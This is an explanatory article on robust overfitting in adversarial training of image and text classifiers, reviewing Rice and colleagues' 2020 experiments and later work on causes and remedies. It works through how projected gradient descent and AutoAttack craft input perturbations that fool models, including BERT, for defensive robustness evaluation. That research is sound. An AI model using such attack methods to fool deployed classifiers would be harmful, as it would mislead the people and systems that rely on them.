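# Robust overfitting in adversarial training, and why validation sets can overstate real-world accuracy

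## Adversarial training and the jobs of training, validation and test data

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. An attack algorithm alters each training example to push the model towards a wrong answer, and training then fits the model to the altered example with its correct label. A known weakness of the method is robust overfitting. Late in training, accuracy under attack often keeps rising on the training examples while it falls on unseen examples.

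Engineers can catch the fall by checking the model against separate validation data during training. This check depends on the validation data being independent of the training data. If both sets contain photographs of the same street, frames of the same recording or files from the same weeks, the fall may not show, and engineers may report higher accuracy than the model will achieve in use.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

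An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make that answer wrong. The US standards institute NIST (2025) gives the example of an image that people still recognise correctly but the model assigns to a class the attacker chose.

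Small changes can do this because they add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the simplest case, a model whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker moves each of *n* inputs by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so if the average size of a weight is 0.05, shifting each input by 0.03 raises the score by about 4.6. Random noise of the same size changes the score much less because its effects on different inputs mostly cancel out.

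*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, which include how much the attacker may change the input. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. A "white-box" attacker knows the model and its weights, while a "black-box" attacker can at most send it inputs and read the outputs. For images, the usual limit on capability, called an ℓ∞ limit, is that no pixel value may change by more than ε. Digital images commonly store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 allows eight steps up or down at every pixel. The other common limit, ℓ2, caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate the whole permitted change in a few pixels.

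Real attackers are not bound by such limits. Someone disguising malware can rewrite as much of the file as they like, as long as the program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues call the pixel limits highly restrictive compared with real threats, but defend them because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too. A model that withstands attacks within the limits may still fail under realistic ones. Robustness figures are therefore meaningful only alongside their threat model, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models.

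### Training as a minimum of a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula. For a training set of *n* examples it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ is the model with weights θ, and δ is a perturbation, a change to the input from the set Δ that the threat model allows. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker solves the inner maximization, finding the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The trainer then looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low, which is the outer minimization.

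In practice, the attack and the weight update alternate. The training program takes a batch of examples, runs the attack on each with the weights frozen, and then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on the attacked versions. It discards those versions and makes new ones in the next epoch, or full pass through the training set, because the weights have changed. A ten-step attack needs ten gradient computations per batch before the one that updates the weights, so adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training.

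Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective as an average loss over the whole data distribution, while the formula above sums the loss over the training examples. If that average were close to zero, almost no allowed attack on new data would succeed. Robust overfitting is possible because training can reduce only the finite sum, and a small sum doesn't show how well the model will do on images outside the training set.

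### One attack, step by step

No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD increases the loss by descending on its negative. Each step updates the perturbation as follows.

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),\,y\big)\Big)$$

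The gradient ∇ shows, for each pixel, whether raising its value would raise the loss and how steeply. PGD keeps only the sign and moves every pixel by the same step size α in that direction. Clipping is the projection step, which reduces any change larger than the limit ε back to ε.

Suppose an image of a cat has two pixels, $x = (0.50, 0.40)$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's score is $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.4$, where a positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "truck". The score for this image is 1.50 − 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.30, so the model is right. With the standard logistic loss, which is log(1 + e^(−score)) for a cat, the gradient at this point is (−1.28, +0.85). Its signs are (−1, +1), so darkening the first pixel and brightening the second raises the loss. Let the step size be 0.04 and the limit 0.10.

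| Step | Change before projection | Change after projection | Input | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | (0.50, 0.40) | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 1 | (−0.04, +0.04) | (−0.04, +0.04) | (0.46, 0.44) | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 2 | (−0.08, +0.08) | (−0.08, +0.08) | (0.42, 0.48) | −0.10 | 0.74 |
| 3 | (−0.12, +0.12) | (−0.10, +0.10) | (0.40, 0.50) | −0.20 | 0.80 |

After the second step, the model classifies the input as "truck". The third step overshoots the limit, and the projection moves the input back to the corner of the allowed square. The loss there is as high as the threat model permits, so further steps would not change the input.

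For a model this simple, a single step of 0.10 would have reached the same corner, which is the exact worst case. This one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the input moves, so PGD takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. It also commonly starts from a random point inside the limit, and with real images the attack must keep every pixel value between 0 and 1.

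### Robust accuracy, and why the final score needs stronger attacks

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered examples that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack, and robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. Suppose a model gets 850 of 1,000 test images right, and PGD finds a successful perturbation for 300 of those 850. Clean accuracy is then 85%, robust accuracy 55% and robust error 45%.

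The 55% is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of examples on which the model is right for every allowed perturbation, and checking them all is in general computationally infeasible. A successful attack proves the model vulnerable at that image, but an attack may fail simply because it is too weak. Weak attacks therefore make models look more robust than they are, and NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that passed weak tests and later failed stronger ones.

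PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to a model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify two. The first is the fixed step size, which suits some models and not others. The second is the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in the correct class increases. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by a thousand leaves its predictions unchanged, but the computer may then round the gradient to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, so the model appears robust.

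Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm with a different loss, which divides the lead of the correct class by the distance between the highest and third-highest scores, so that multiplying all the scores has no effect;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that produces an error;
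- Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs no gradient at all.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In the example above, a second attack might fail on many of the 300 images that PGD broke but break 40 others. The combined robust accuracy would then be 51%, lower than under either attack alone.

Running AutoAttack's four attacks takes far more computation than a short PGD run, so researchers usually use PGD during training and validation and keep AutoAttack for the finished model. Training has also fitted the model to PGD in particular, so a final score from PGD alone would miss any weakness that PGD is bad at finding. AutoAttack has no settings to tune for each model, which makes its scores easier to compare. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test, and Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacks that the evaluator designs against the specific defence.

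### What each data set is for

Adversarial training fits the model's weights by minimising a loss summed over the training examples alone, so a high score on those examples may reflect little more than memorisation.

Researchers use validation data to choose settings that training doesn't fit, such as the size of the network, the learning rate (how far the weights move at each update) and how long to train. During a run, the program saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, for example one per epoch. Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint that scores best on validation data instead of the last one. A robust model is scored on its accuracy under attack, so the program has to generate new attacks on the validation images for every checkpoint. Goodfellow and colleagues were already using validation error on adversarial examples to choose when to stop in 2014.

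Test data give the final estimate of accuracy, after all choices have been made. They have to be separate from the validation data because picking the highest of many scores favors models that scored well by chance. On 1,000 validation images, a model whose true robust accuracy is 50% will typically score a point or two above or below that by chance. The highest-scoring of 200 checkpoints was probably lucky, so its validation score is likely to overstate its accuracy somewhat. The test score becomes inflated in the same way if a researcher uses it to choose a checkpoint. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, object to that practice because it leaks information about the test set into the choice of model.

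All of this assumes that the validation and test data are fully held out, meaning that they were not used for fitting and are independent of the examples that were. Whether they are independent depends on how the data were divided. For example, if a weather station records the temperature every hour for a year, the reading at one o'clock is usually close to the readings at noon and at two. This similarity between observations close together in time or space is called autocorrelation.

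A random split assigns each example to the training, validation or test set by chance. If the examples are hourly readings and one in ten goes into the test set, most test hours have a neighbouring hour in the training set, so a model that merely copies the nearest training reading will score very well. A blocked split keeps whole groups together, for instance by putting every reading from July in the test set, which leaves that model no nearby readings to copy.

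If the model is meant to forecast the station's readings for next month, the random split has caused leakage, meaning that the model received information about the test examples in training that it will not have in use. If the model is meant to fill in the occasional hour when the sensor failed, the random split is fair, because the neighbouring readings will be available in use too.

### Three gaps

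People use "overfitting" and "generalisation gap" for several different shortfalls. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019), for example, uses "generalization gap" only for the chance error from testing on a finite sample, unlike most of the literature. Suppose a model has a robust accuracy of 90% on its training data, 52% on validation data, 50% on test data and 41% in use, all under the same attack.

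The drop from 90% to 52% is the gap between training and held-out accuracy. Any large network normally has some gap. In robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues named in 2020, further training widens the gap by raising training accuracy and lowering held-out accuracy.

Accuracy falls from 52% on the validation set to 50% on the test set. Part of this gap arises because the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy scored well partly by chance. Recht and colleagues use the term "adaptivity gap" for the corresponding effect on an overused test set to which researchers have adapted their models. Validation and test accuracy also differ if the validation set overlaps with the training data and the test set does not. If both overlap with the training data to the same degree, as they will after one random split of a single collection, their scores can agree closely and both be too high.

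The drop from 50% to 41% is the gap between test accuracy and accuracy in use. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, such as data from new cities, other cameras or next year's malware. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists the poor transfer of benchmark results to the real world among the longstanding complaints about benchmarks. Another cause is leakage into the test set, which makes the test too easy. In both cases, users see a model that does worse than its makers promised. To tell the two causes apart, they need to see how the makers split their data.

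Robust overfitting belongs to the first of these gaps, but whether anyone notices it depends on the other two. With independent validation data, robust accuracy on the validation set starts to fall when the model begins to overfit, and early stopping picks a checkpoint from before the drop. If the validation images closely resemble the training images, accuracy may keep rising on both. Early stopping then keeps a late checkpoint, a test set from the same split doesn't reveal the problem, and the drop in robust accuracy first appears when the model is in use.

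## The 2020 experiments that found robust overfitting

By 2020, researchers commonly trained image classifiers for as long as they could. A large network can learn to classify every training image correctly, and in ordinary training such a close fit rarely harms accuracy on new data, despite the warning in classical statistics. Test performance usually keeps improving slowly until the end. Many researchers still saved the best checkpoint, but it was usually one of the last.

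Rice and colleagues trained more than 75 models to check whether adversarial training behaves the same way, and found that it does not. On all four image datasets they tried, robust accuracy on the test images peaked partway through training and then fell.

### The CIFAR-10 curve

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Rice and colleagues used it to repeat the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues had introduced. They trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet, a standard type of image classifier, for 200 epochs. The attack was PGD with ten steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255 per pixel. The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150.

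Nothing looked unusual for the first 100 epochs. Just after the first cut in the learning rate, robust error on the test images dropped sharply to 43.2%, its lowest value in the run. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while robust error on the training images kept falling. By the end, the model misclassified about 820 more of the 10,000 test images under PGD attack than it had at the best checkpoint. With a test set of that size, chance typically moves a score by about half a point, so the eight-point rise is far too large to be explained by which images were in the set.

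Clean accuracy did not reveal the overfitting. The model misclassified 13.9% of unaltered test images at its most robust checkpoint and 13.4% at the end of training, so an engineer watching only clean accuracy would have seen a slight improvement and let the training continue.

### Other image collections and other attacks

Rice and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on three more image collections. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-100 has small images in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives error rates on test images in per cent. "Lowest" is the lowest robust error at any checkpoint, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

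| Data set | Attack limit | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Rise | Clean error, from most robust checkpoint to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 10.2 → 10.0 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 | 7.2 → 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | 13.9 → 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 | 11.3 → 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | 47.3 → 45.9 |
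| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 | 37.5 → 39.9 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | 37.0 → 50.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 | 40.1 → 63.2 |

Robust error rose in every row, though by very different amounts. Each rise is slightly overstated because it is measured from the lowest of many fluctuating scores, which is low partly by luck. This overstatement matters little for a rise of eight points but could account for a fair part of the 1.2-point rise in the second row.

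The two ImageNet rows have the largest rises and are the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues started from robust models that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) had released publicly in *Robustness (Python Library)*, and trained them further at a low learning rate. The released ℓ∞ model had a robust error of 66.4%. Further training first lowered this to 62.7% and then raised it to an average of 85.5%, with a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs. Unlike on SVHN and CIFAR-10, clean error also rose steeply, so these models were getting worse in general, not only less robust.

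Rice and colleagues also give inconsistent values for the ℓ2 limit on ImageNet. It is 76/255 in their main table, 128/255 in their text and 3 in an appendix, and the version published at ICML repeats the first two values. The scores that Engstrom and colleagues published with the model suggest that the limit was 3. Engstrom and colleagues measured a robust error of 64.8% at a limit of 3 and 45.6% at a limit of 0.5, which is almost exactly 128/255. Only the 64.8% figure is close to the 63.0% that Rice and colleagues found at their best checkpoint.

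Robust overfitting also occurs without PGD training. When Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with the one-step fast gradient sign method, robust error rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. One-step training can also fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to withstand the weak one-step attack but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. An engineer can detect catastrophic overfitting by running PGD on a batch of training images, but this check doesn't reveal robust overfitting, because robust accuracy on the training images is still rising.

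### The role of the learning rate

Robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 began soon after the first cut in the learning rate, so the sudden cut may have been the cause. But overfitting also occurred under four gentler schedules that Rice and colleagues tried on a smaller network, an 18-layer ResNet. One schedule lowered the rate in small steps over 500 epochs, one lowered it linearly, one followed a cosine curve, and one raised the rate from zero and brought it back down. These schedules made the learning curves smoother, but none produced a checkpoint as good as the best one from the sudden cut.

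On SVHN, where training began at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, robust error started to rise before the rate was cut. In the ℓ2 run, the rise began after the ninth epoch. A low learning rate therefore seems to matter more than the timing of the cut, although these runs do not show why.

Short training schedules can hide robust overfitting. With one-step training, a learning rate that rose and then fell, and 50 epochs, the last checkpoint had a robust error of 53.2%, about as good as the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run. But the model was undertrained with fewer epochs and overfitted with more, so someone still had to find the right stopping point before the run.

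### What early stopping did for TRADES

Robust overfitting complicated the comparison of training methods. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues published TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty grows with the difference between the model's predictions for an image and for its attacked version. They reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, and other researchers generally considered this a substantial advance on plain PGD training.

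Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code to the end of a 200-epoch schedule. Robust error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end, so the original result had depended on stopping early. The public code trained for only 76 epochs, stopping one epoch after it first cut the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues continued that schedule to 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after the cut had the best test score.

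They then selected the best checkpoint from plain PGD training as well. It had a robust error of 42.3% with the same network and 20-step evaluation attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, slightly lower than the published TRADES figure. A somewhat stronger PGD attack raised both errors, to 43.2% for plain training and 45.0% for TRADES.

These differences of one or two points are too small to establish that plain training is better. Rice and colleagues report how much scores varied between epochs, but not how much they would vary between training runs with different random starts. The comparison does show how much the stopping point matters. TRADES at its best checkpoint appears to lead plain training at its last checkpoint by about eight points, but the lead disappears if both stop early.

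Rice and colleagues conclude from this that early stopping alone can match virtually all the recent gains over plain PGD training. They cite four methods in support but re-ran only TRADES, so their evidence is much stronger for TRADES than for the other three.

### Choosing the checkpoint with validation images

Rice and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the comparison with TRADES. Both sides chose their checkpoints by looking at test-set performance, so both scores are probably somewhat too high. This practice also favors methods whose scores vary more from epoch to epoch, because they have more chances of a lucky high score.

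To test whether early stopping works without this fault, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 training set and trained the 18-layer network on the rest. They selected a checkpoint by its performance under attack on these validation images, and only then evaluated it on the test set, where its robust error was 46.9%. The best checkpoint of the run, which a researcher could identify only by consulting the test set, had a robust error of 46.7%. Selecting by validation performance therefore gave an error 0.2 percentage points above the run's best, whereas training the larger network to the end raised its error by eight points.

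The 1,000 held-out images were enough to compare checkpoints, even though a single robust error of about 47% measured on them is uncertain by roughly 1.5 percentage points. All the checkpoints were tested on the same images, so an unusually hard set would raise every checkpoint's error by a similar amount and hardly change their order. The rise in robust error was also large enough to distinguish from noise. Attacking 1,000 images once per epoch adds only about 2% to the computation needed to attack and train on the other 49,000.

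Throughout the run, the validation curve closely matched the test curve, and both turned upwards while the loss on the training images continued to fall. So in the experiment that gave robust overfitting its name, the overfitting was visible on the validation set as it happened. This contradicts a common description of the effect, in which results on the validation set keep improving while results on truly new data get worse. That description fits only when the validation images are not independent of the training images.

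The validation and test images both came from CIFAR-10, so the agreement between the two results shows only that 1,000 independent images can stand in for 10,000 others of the same kind. Rice and colleagues did not test the selected model on photographs from any other source.

### Wider networks

A pattern called double descent partly explains why large networks usually avoid overfitting in ordinary training. As networks get larger, test error first falls, then rises as they approach the size at which they can just fit the whole training set, and then falls again. Longer training also lets a model fit its data more closely, so one might expect robust error to fall again with enough training or a large enough network.

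Rice and colleagues tested this with 28-layer Wide ResNets of different widths, where the width determines how many features each layer computes. Double descent appeared as they increased the width. The second fall began at about five times the basic width, when the networks could not yet fit all the attacked training images. Robust overfitting appeared at every width.

| Width of the network | Lowest robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) | Rise |
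|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times basic width | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| 20 times basic width | 41.8 | 48.8 | 7.0 |

Doubling the network's width improved both the best checkpoint and the last one, but the last was still seven points worse. Even with roughly four times as many weights, the wider network at the end of training was clearly worse than the narrower one at its best checkpoint. Training past the best checkpoint did harm at every size, so size and training time have separate effects. Double descent explains the benefit of size but not robust overfitting.

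### Regularisation and extra data

Engineers have many other remedies for overfitting, most of them forms of regularisation, which means restricting a model so that it cannot fit its training data too closely. Rice and colleagues tried several on the 18-layer network, with CIFAR-10 and a limit of 8/255:

- ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularisation add a penalty for large weights to the loss, based on their absolute values or on their squares;
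- cutout blanks out a random square of each training image;
- mixup blends pairs of training images and blends their labels in the same proportions;
- semi-supervised training adds 500,000 images from another collection, with labels supplied by an ordinary classifier.

For each method, they searched for the setting that worked best.

| Method | Final robust error (%) | Lowest robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|
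| Early stopping on validation images | 46.9 | 46.7 |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 53.0 | 48.6 |
| ℓ2 regularisation | 55.2 | 46.4 |
| Cutout | 48.8 | 46.7 |
| Mixup | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| Semi-supervised training | 47.1 | 40.2 |

The final column shows how each method does without checkpoint selection, except for early stopping, where the "final" model is the checkpoint selected using the validation images. None of the alternatives beat early stopping in this column. The lowest column shows how much each method could add to early stopping, if we ignore that the checkpoints were chosen using the test set. The weight penalties, cutout and mixup could add almost nothing. Mixup, the best of them, improved on 46.7% by 0.4 points, which is less than the measurement uncertainty.

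In the row for ℓ2 regularisation, both the preprint and the published version give the difference between the two errors as 55.2, which is the final error repeated. The correct difference is 8.8. An appendix to the preprint gives that difference but lists the final error as 51.4%, which is inconsistent with it. Rice and colleagues also call ℓ2 the best of the weight penalties, although ℓ1 ends 2.2 points lower in their own table. These discrepancies do not affect the main result, since even 51.4% is well above the 46.9% from early stopping.

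The learning curves show why the weight penalties failed. A weak penalty didn't stop robust overfitting. A strong one did, but only by making the model worse on both training and test images, which left robust error on the two almost identical. A small gap between training and test accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model is good. Mixup came closer to preventing robust overfitting, as robust test error fell fairly steadily during training. But that error still ended higher than with early stopping, and the model misclassified 23.3% of unaltered images, compared with 18.2% for the early-stopped model.

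Only extra data gave a substantial gain. Semi-supervised training showed no severe robust overfitting, but its robust error varied by almost ten points from one epoch to another, even after the training error had settled. Averaged over the last five epochs, it did no better than early stopping. Rice and colleagues got a robust error of 40.2% by picking the best checkpoint, more than six points below anything else in the table. Some of that gain must be luck, because they chose the checkpoint with the lowest test error when the error was varying so much. Most of it is probably real, since Carmon and colleagues had already reported 38.5% in 2019 with the same extra images and a larger network. So a validation set was still needed even where robust overfitting was mild, in this case to avoid ending on a bad epoch.

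### The same effect in text classifiers

All of these experiments used images. Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for the effect in models that classify text. They started with BERT and DeBERTa, which had already learned general patterns of English from large amounts of text. They then trained these networks further to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative (the SST-2 data set) and to sort news items into four topics (AG News).

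A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. PGD can't change a word by 8/255, but it can shift the numbers in the word's embedding slightly, just as it shifts pixels. Zhu and Rao applied three existing adversarial training methods that do this, each with ten attack steps.

With BERT on SST-2, the loss on attacked training sentences fell to zero within a few epochs under all three methods. The loss on attacked test sentences rose from the start and kept rising for 100 epochs. Unlike the image models, the text models showed no initial improvement on test data. Zhu and Rao found similar results with DeBERTa and with AG News.

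They also attacked the training sentences again from new random starting points. The models still classified almost all of them correctly under two of the methods. Accuracy began to drop sharply even on these sentences when the attack took more than the ten steps used in training. Zhu and Rao concluded that the models had memorised the attacked training data and had also become fitted to one strength of attack.

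Their main evidence, however, is a rise in loss, which is weaker evidence than a fall in accuracy. A model's loss can rise while its accuracy stays the same if it becomes more confident in answers that were already wrong. They also ran each experiment only once, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The rise itself is better supported, since it appeared across two models, two data sets and three training methods.

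Familiar remedies did as little here as they had for images. Penalties on large weights did not stop the rise in test loss. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, stopped it only when it disabled at least 70% of the units, and robust accuracy was then poor. Better results came from a technique called flooding, which replaces the loss $J$ with

$$|J - b| + b$$

where $b$ is a small number that the engineer chooses. While the loss is above $b$, this expression equals $J$ and training proceeds as usual. If the loss drops below $b$, the expression starts to rise, so training pushes the loss back up. The model can then never fit its training data perfectly. With $b$ set to 0.1, the loss on attacked test sentences stayed low for the whole run, and robust accuracy under PGD improved.

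The improvement did not carry over reliably to attacks on actual words. Zhu and Rao tested the SST-2 models with TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until the classifier makes a mistake. Robust accuracy for BERT was 7.0% without adversarial training. The three training methods gave 8.9%, 14.6% and 6.3%, and adding flooding changed these to 11.9%, 11.2% and 6.8%. Flooding clearly helped the first method, made almost no difference to the third, and hurt the second, which had been the most robust. Even the best of these models failed on more than 85% of the test sentences, including the few it got wrong without any attack.

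## Experiments on what causes robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues showed when robust overfitting happens but not why. The same networks hardly overfit when trained on the same images without an attack, so the attack must be part of the cause. Later researchers have attributed robust overfitting to the labels of attacked images, particular groups of training examples, the cut in the learning rate, the shape of the loss around the trained weights, the instability of the training algorithm, and the attacked data. These explanations overlap, and most of them have led to a remedy.

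Most of the experiments train an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are that network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. When four research groups trained the network with plain PGD, its robust accuracy was 47% to 48% at the best checkpoint and 41% to 43% at the end of training, so a successful remedy has to prevent a fall of five or six points.

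### Wrong labels and memorisation

Training labels are usually "one-hot": they give one class a probability of 100% and every other class 0%. Adversarial training copies this label from the original image to the attacked one. That is reasonable for a clear photograph of a cat, but if the cat already looked a little like a dog, the attacked version may look even more like one, and "100% cat" is then too confident. Because the loss keeps falling as the model's confidence approaches 100%, training keeps pushing that confidence higher than the image justifies.

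Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, argue that networks memorise these badly labelled images late in training and lose robust accuracy on new images as a result. They first tested whether a network can memorise attacked images. They gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, so that a network could fit them only by memorising each image's label, and trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet on them. With TRADES, the network reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training images, which showed that it was large enough to memorise almost all of them. Plain PGD training failed to fit the random labels, apparently because its gradients changed too abruptly between updates, but it succeeded once the researchers mixed in the loss on unaltered images early in training.

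Two results suggest a link between memorisation and robust overfitting. Robust overfitting disappears when the attack limit is small, as it should if a slight attack leaves the labels accurate. Two networks with different random starts also ranked the training images by loss in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means an identical order. Which images are hard therefore depends mostly on the data rather than the training run. But neither result shows that the labels are wrong. An image can be hard for every network because it is unusual, even if its label is right.

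Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, made the idea precise and tested it more directly. Suppose an attack produces images that truly belong to the class "cat" with a probability of 90% and to other classes with a probability of 10%. If all of them keep the label "cat", the effect is the same as if someone had mislabelled one image in ten. For an idealised attack, they proved a lower limit on the share of wrong labels, whose main term is

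$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma}{L}$$

Here ε is the size of the attack, and *q* is the average probability that an unaltered image really belongs to its labelled class. σ describes how strongly that probability curves near the images, and *L* describes how steeply it slopes there. Stronger attacks and more ambiguous images should therefore produce more label noise. As predicted, robust overfitting weakened in the experiments when ε was smaller, and also when the training set contained only images that a group of other models classified confidently.

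Dong, Liu and Shang also separated the attacked images from the process of adversarial training. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, using a model that was already robust, then trained a new network on these fixed images in the ordinary way. With an attack limit of 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted. It did not overfit on the original images, or on images with much larger random noise, which the researchers had chosen to make the test error about as high. The overfitting therefore seems to depend on the attack pushing images towards other classes, since altering the images or making them harder to classify was not enough to cause it.

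One remedy is to soften the labels. Dong, Liu and Shang train one robust model and use its predictions to label the attacked images for a second. Each new label is a weighted average of the first model's prediction, with weight 0.8, and the one-hot label, with weight 0.2. They also divide the first model's class scores by 1.47 to make its predictions less confident. They choose both numbers by how well the resulting predictions fit attacked validation images. The second model had a robust accuracy of 49.05% at its best checkpoint and 48.80% at the end of training. With a weight of 0.5 and a divisor of 2, which Chen and colleagues had suggested in 2021, robust accuracy still fell from 48.76% to 46.33%.

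Dong, Xu and colleagues need only one model. For each training image *x*, they keep a running average *p* of the model's own predictions *f*(*x*) and update it once per epoch:

$$p \leftarrow 0.9\,p + 0.1\,f(x)$$

They add a penalty to the loss when the prediction for the attacked image differs from this average, so an image that the model has never been sure about keeps a soft target. This technique, called temporal ensembling, gave 50.6% at the best checkpoint and 49.6% at the end of training. The 50.6% is probably slightly too high because the researchers chose that checkpoint using the test images. Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, ended at only 44.4%. Giving the softest labels to the images the model is least sure about seems to help.

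### Easy examples or hard ones

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, excluded training examples according to their loss under attack. Robust overfitting disappeared when they excluded small-loss examples starting at the beginning of training, but not when they excluded large-loss examples starting at epoch 100. This seems to conflict with the idea that badly fitting labels cause robust overfitting, since hard images should then do most of the harm. Among the small-loss examples, most of the harm came from those whose loss became small only after the learning rate dropped. Yu and colleagues suggest that as the network becomes more robust, the attack on some images is too weak for the network to learn anything useful from them, and fitting those images makes it worse.

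In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead attribute robust overfitting to hard training examples. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their loss under attack, averaged over all epochs, and trained separate networks on the easiest 10,000 images, the hardest 10,000 and a random 10,000, with equal numbers from each class. The network trained on random images overfit, but the one trained on the easiest images did not. The network trained on the hardest images did hardly better than a trivial classifier on attacked test images, even with longer training or other learning rates. Many of the hardest training images look unusual, and some are ambiguous or have the wrong label.

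Liu and colleagues also estimated an upper limit on each network's Lipschitz constant, which measures how steeply the output can change with the input. The limit was about 150,000 for the network trained on easy images, 940,000 for the one trained on random images and 5.7 million for the one trained on hard images. Such limits can be far above the true values, but their order fits the explanation. To fit a hard image under attack, the network has to change its answer over a short distance, and an attacker can exploit such steep changes.

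Both studies can be largely right because they measure difficulty differently. Consider an image whose loss is 2.5 for the first 100 epochs and 0.5 for the next 100. Its average loss is 1.5, so it could well rank among Liu and colleagues' hard examples. From epoch 100, however, Yu and colleagues would count it as a small-loss example. It would belong to the group whose loss became small late, and that group did most of the harm. An image with a loss of 0.2 throughout is easy by either measure, and such images did little harm in either study.

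The term "small loss" is misleading. In their remedy for CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues set the boundary at 1.5, which is the loss when the model gives the correct class a probability of only 22%. The training program checks an image's loss each time it comes up and ignores the image while its loss is below the boundary, so the group of excluded images can change during training. This prevents the network from fitting any image closely, whether it is easy or hard. The method resembles the flooding that Zhu and Rao used on text classifiers, but with a separate limit for each example. The experiment is therefore good evidence that close fitting does harm, but much weaker evidence that easy images are to blame.

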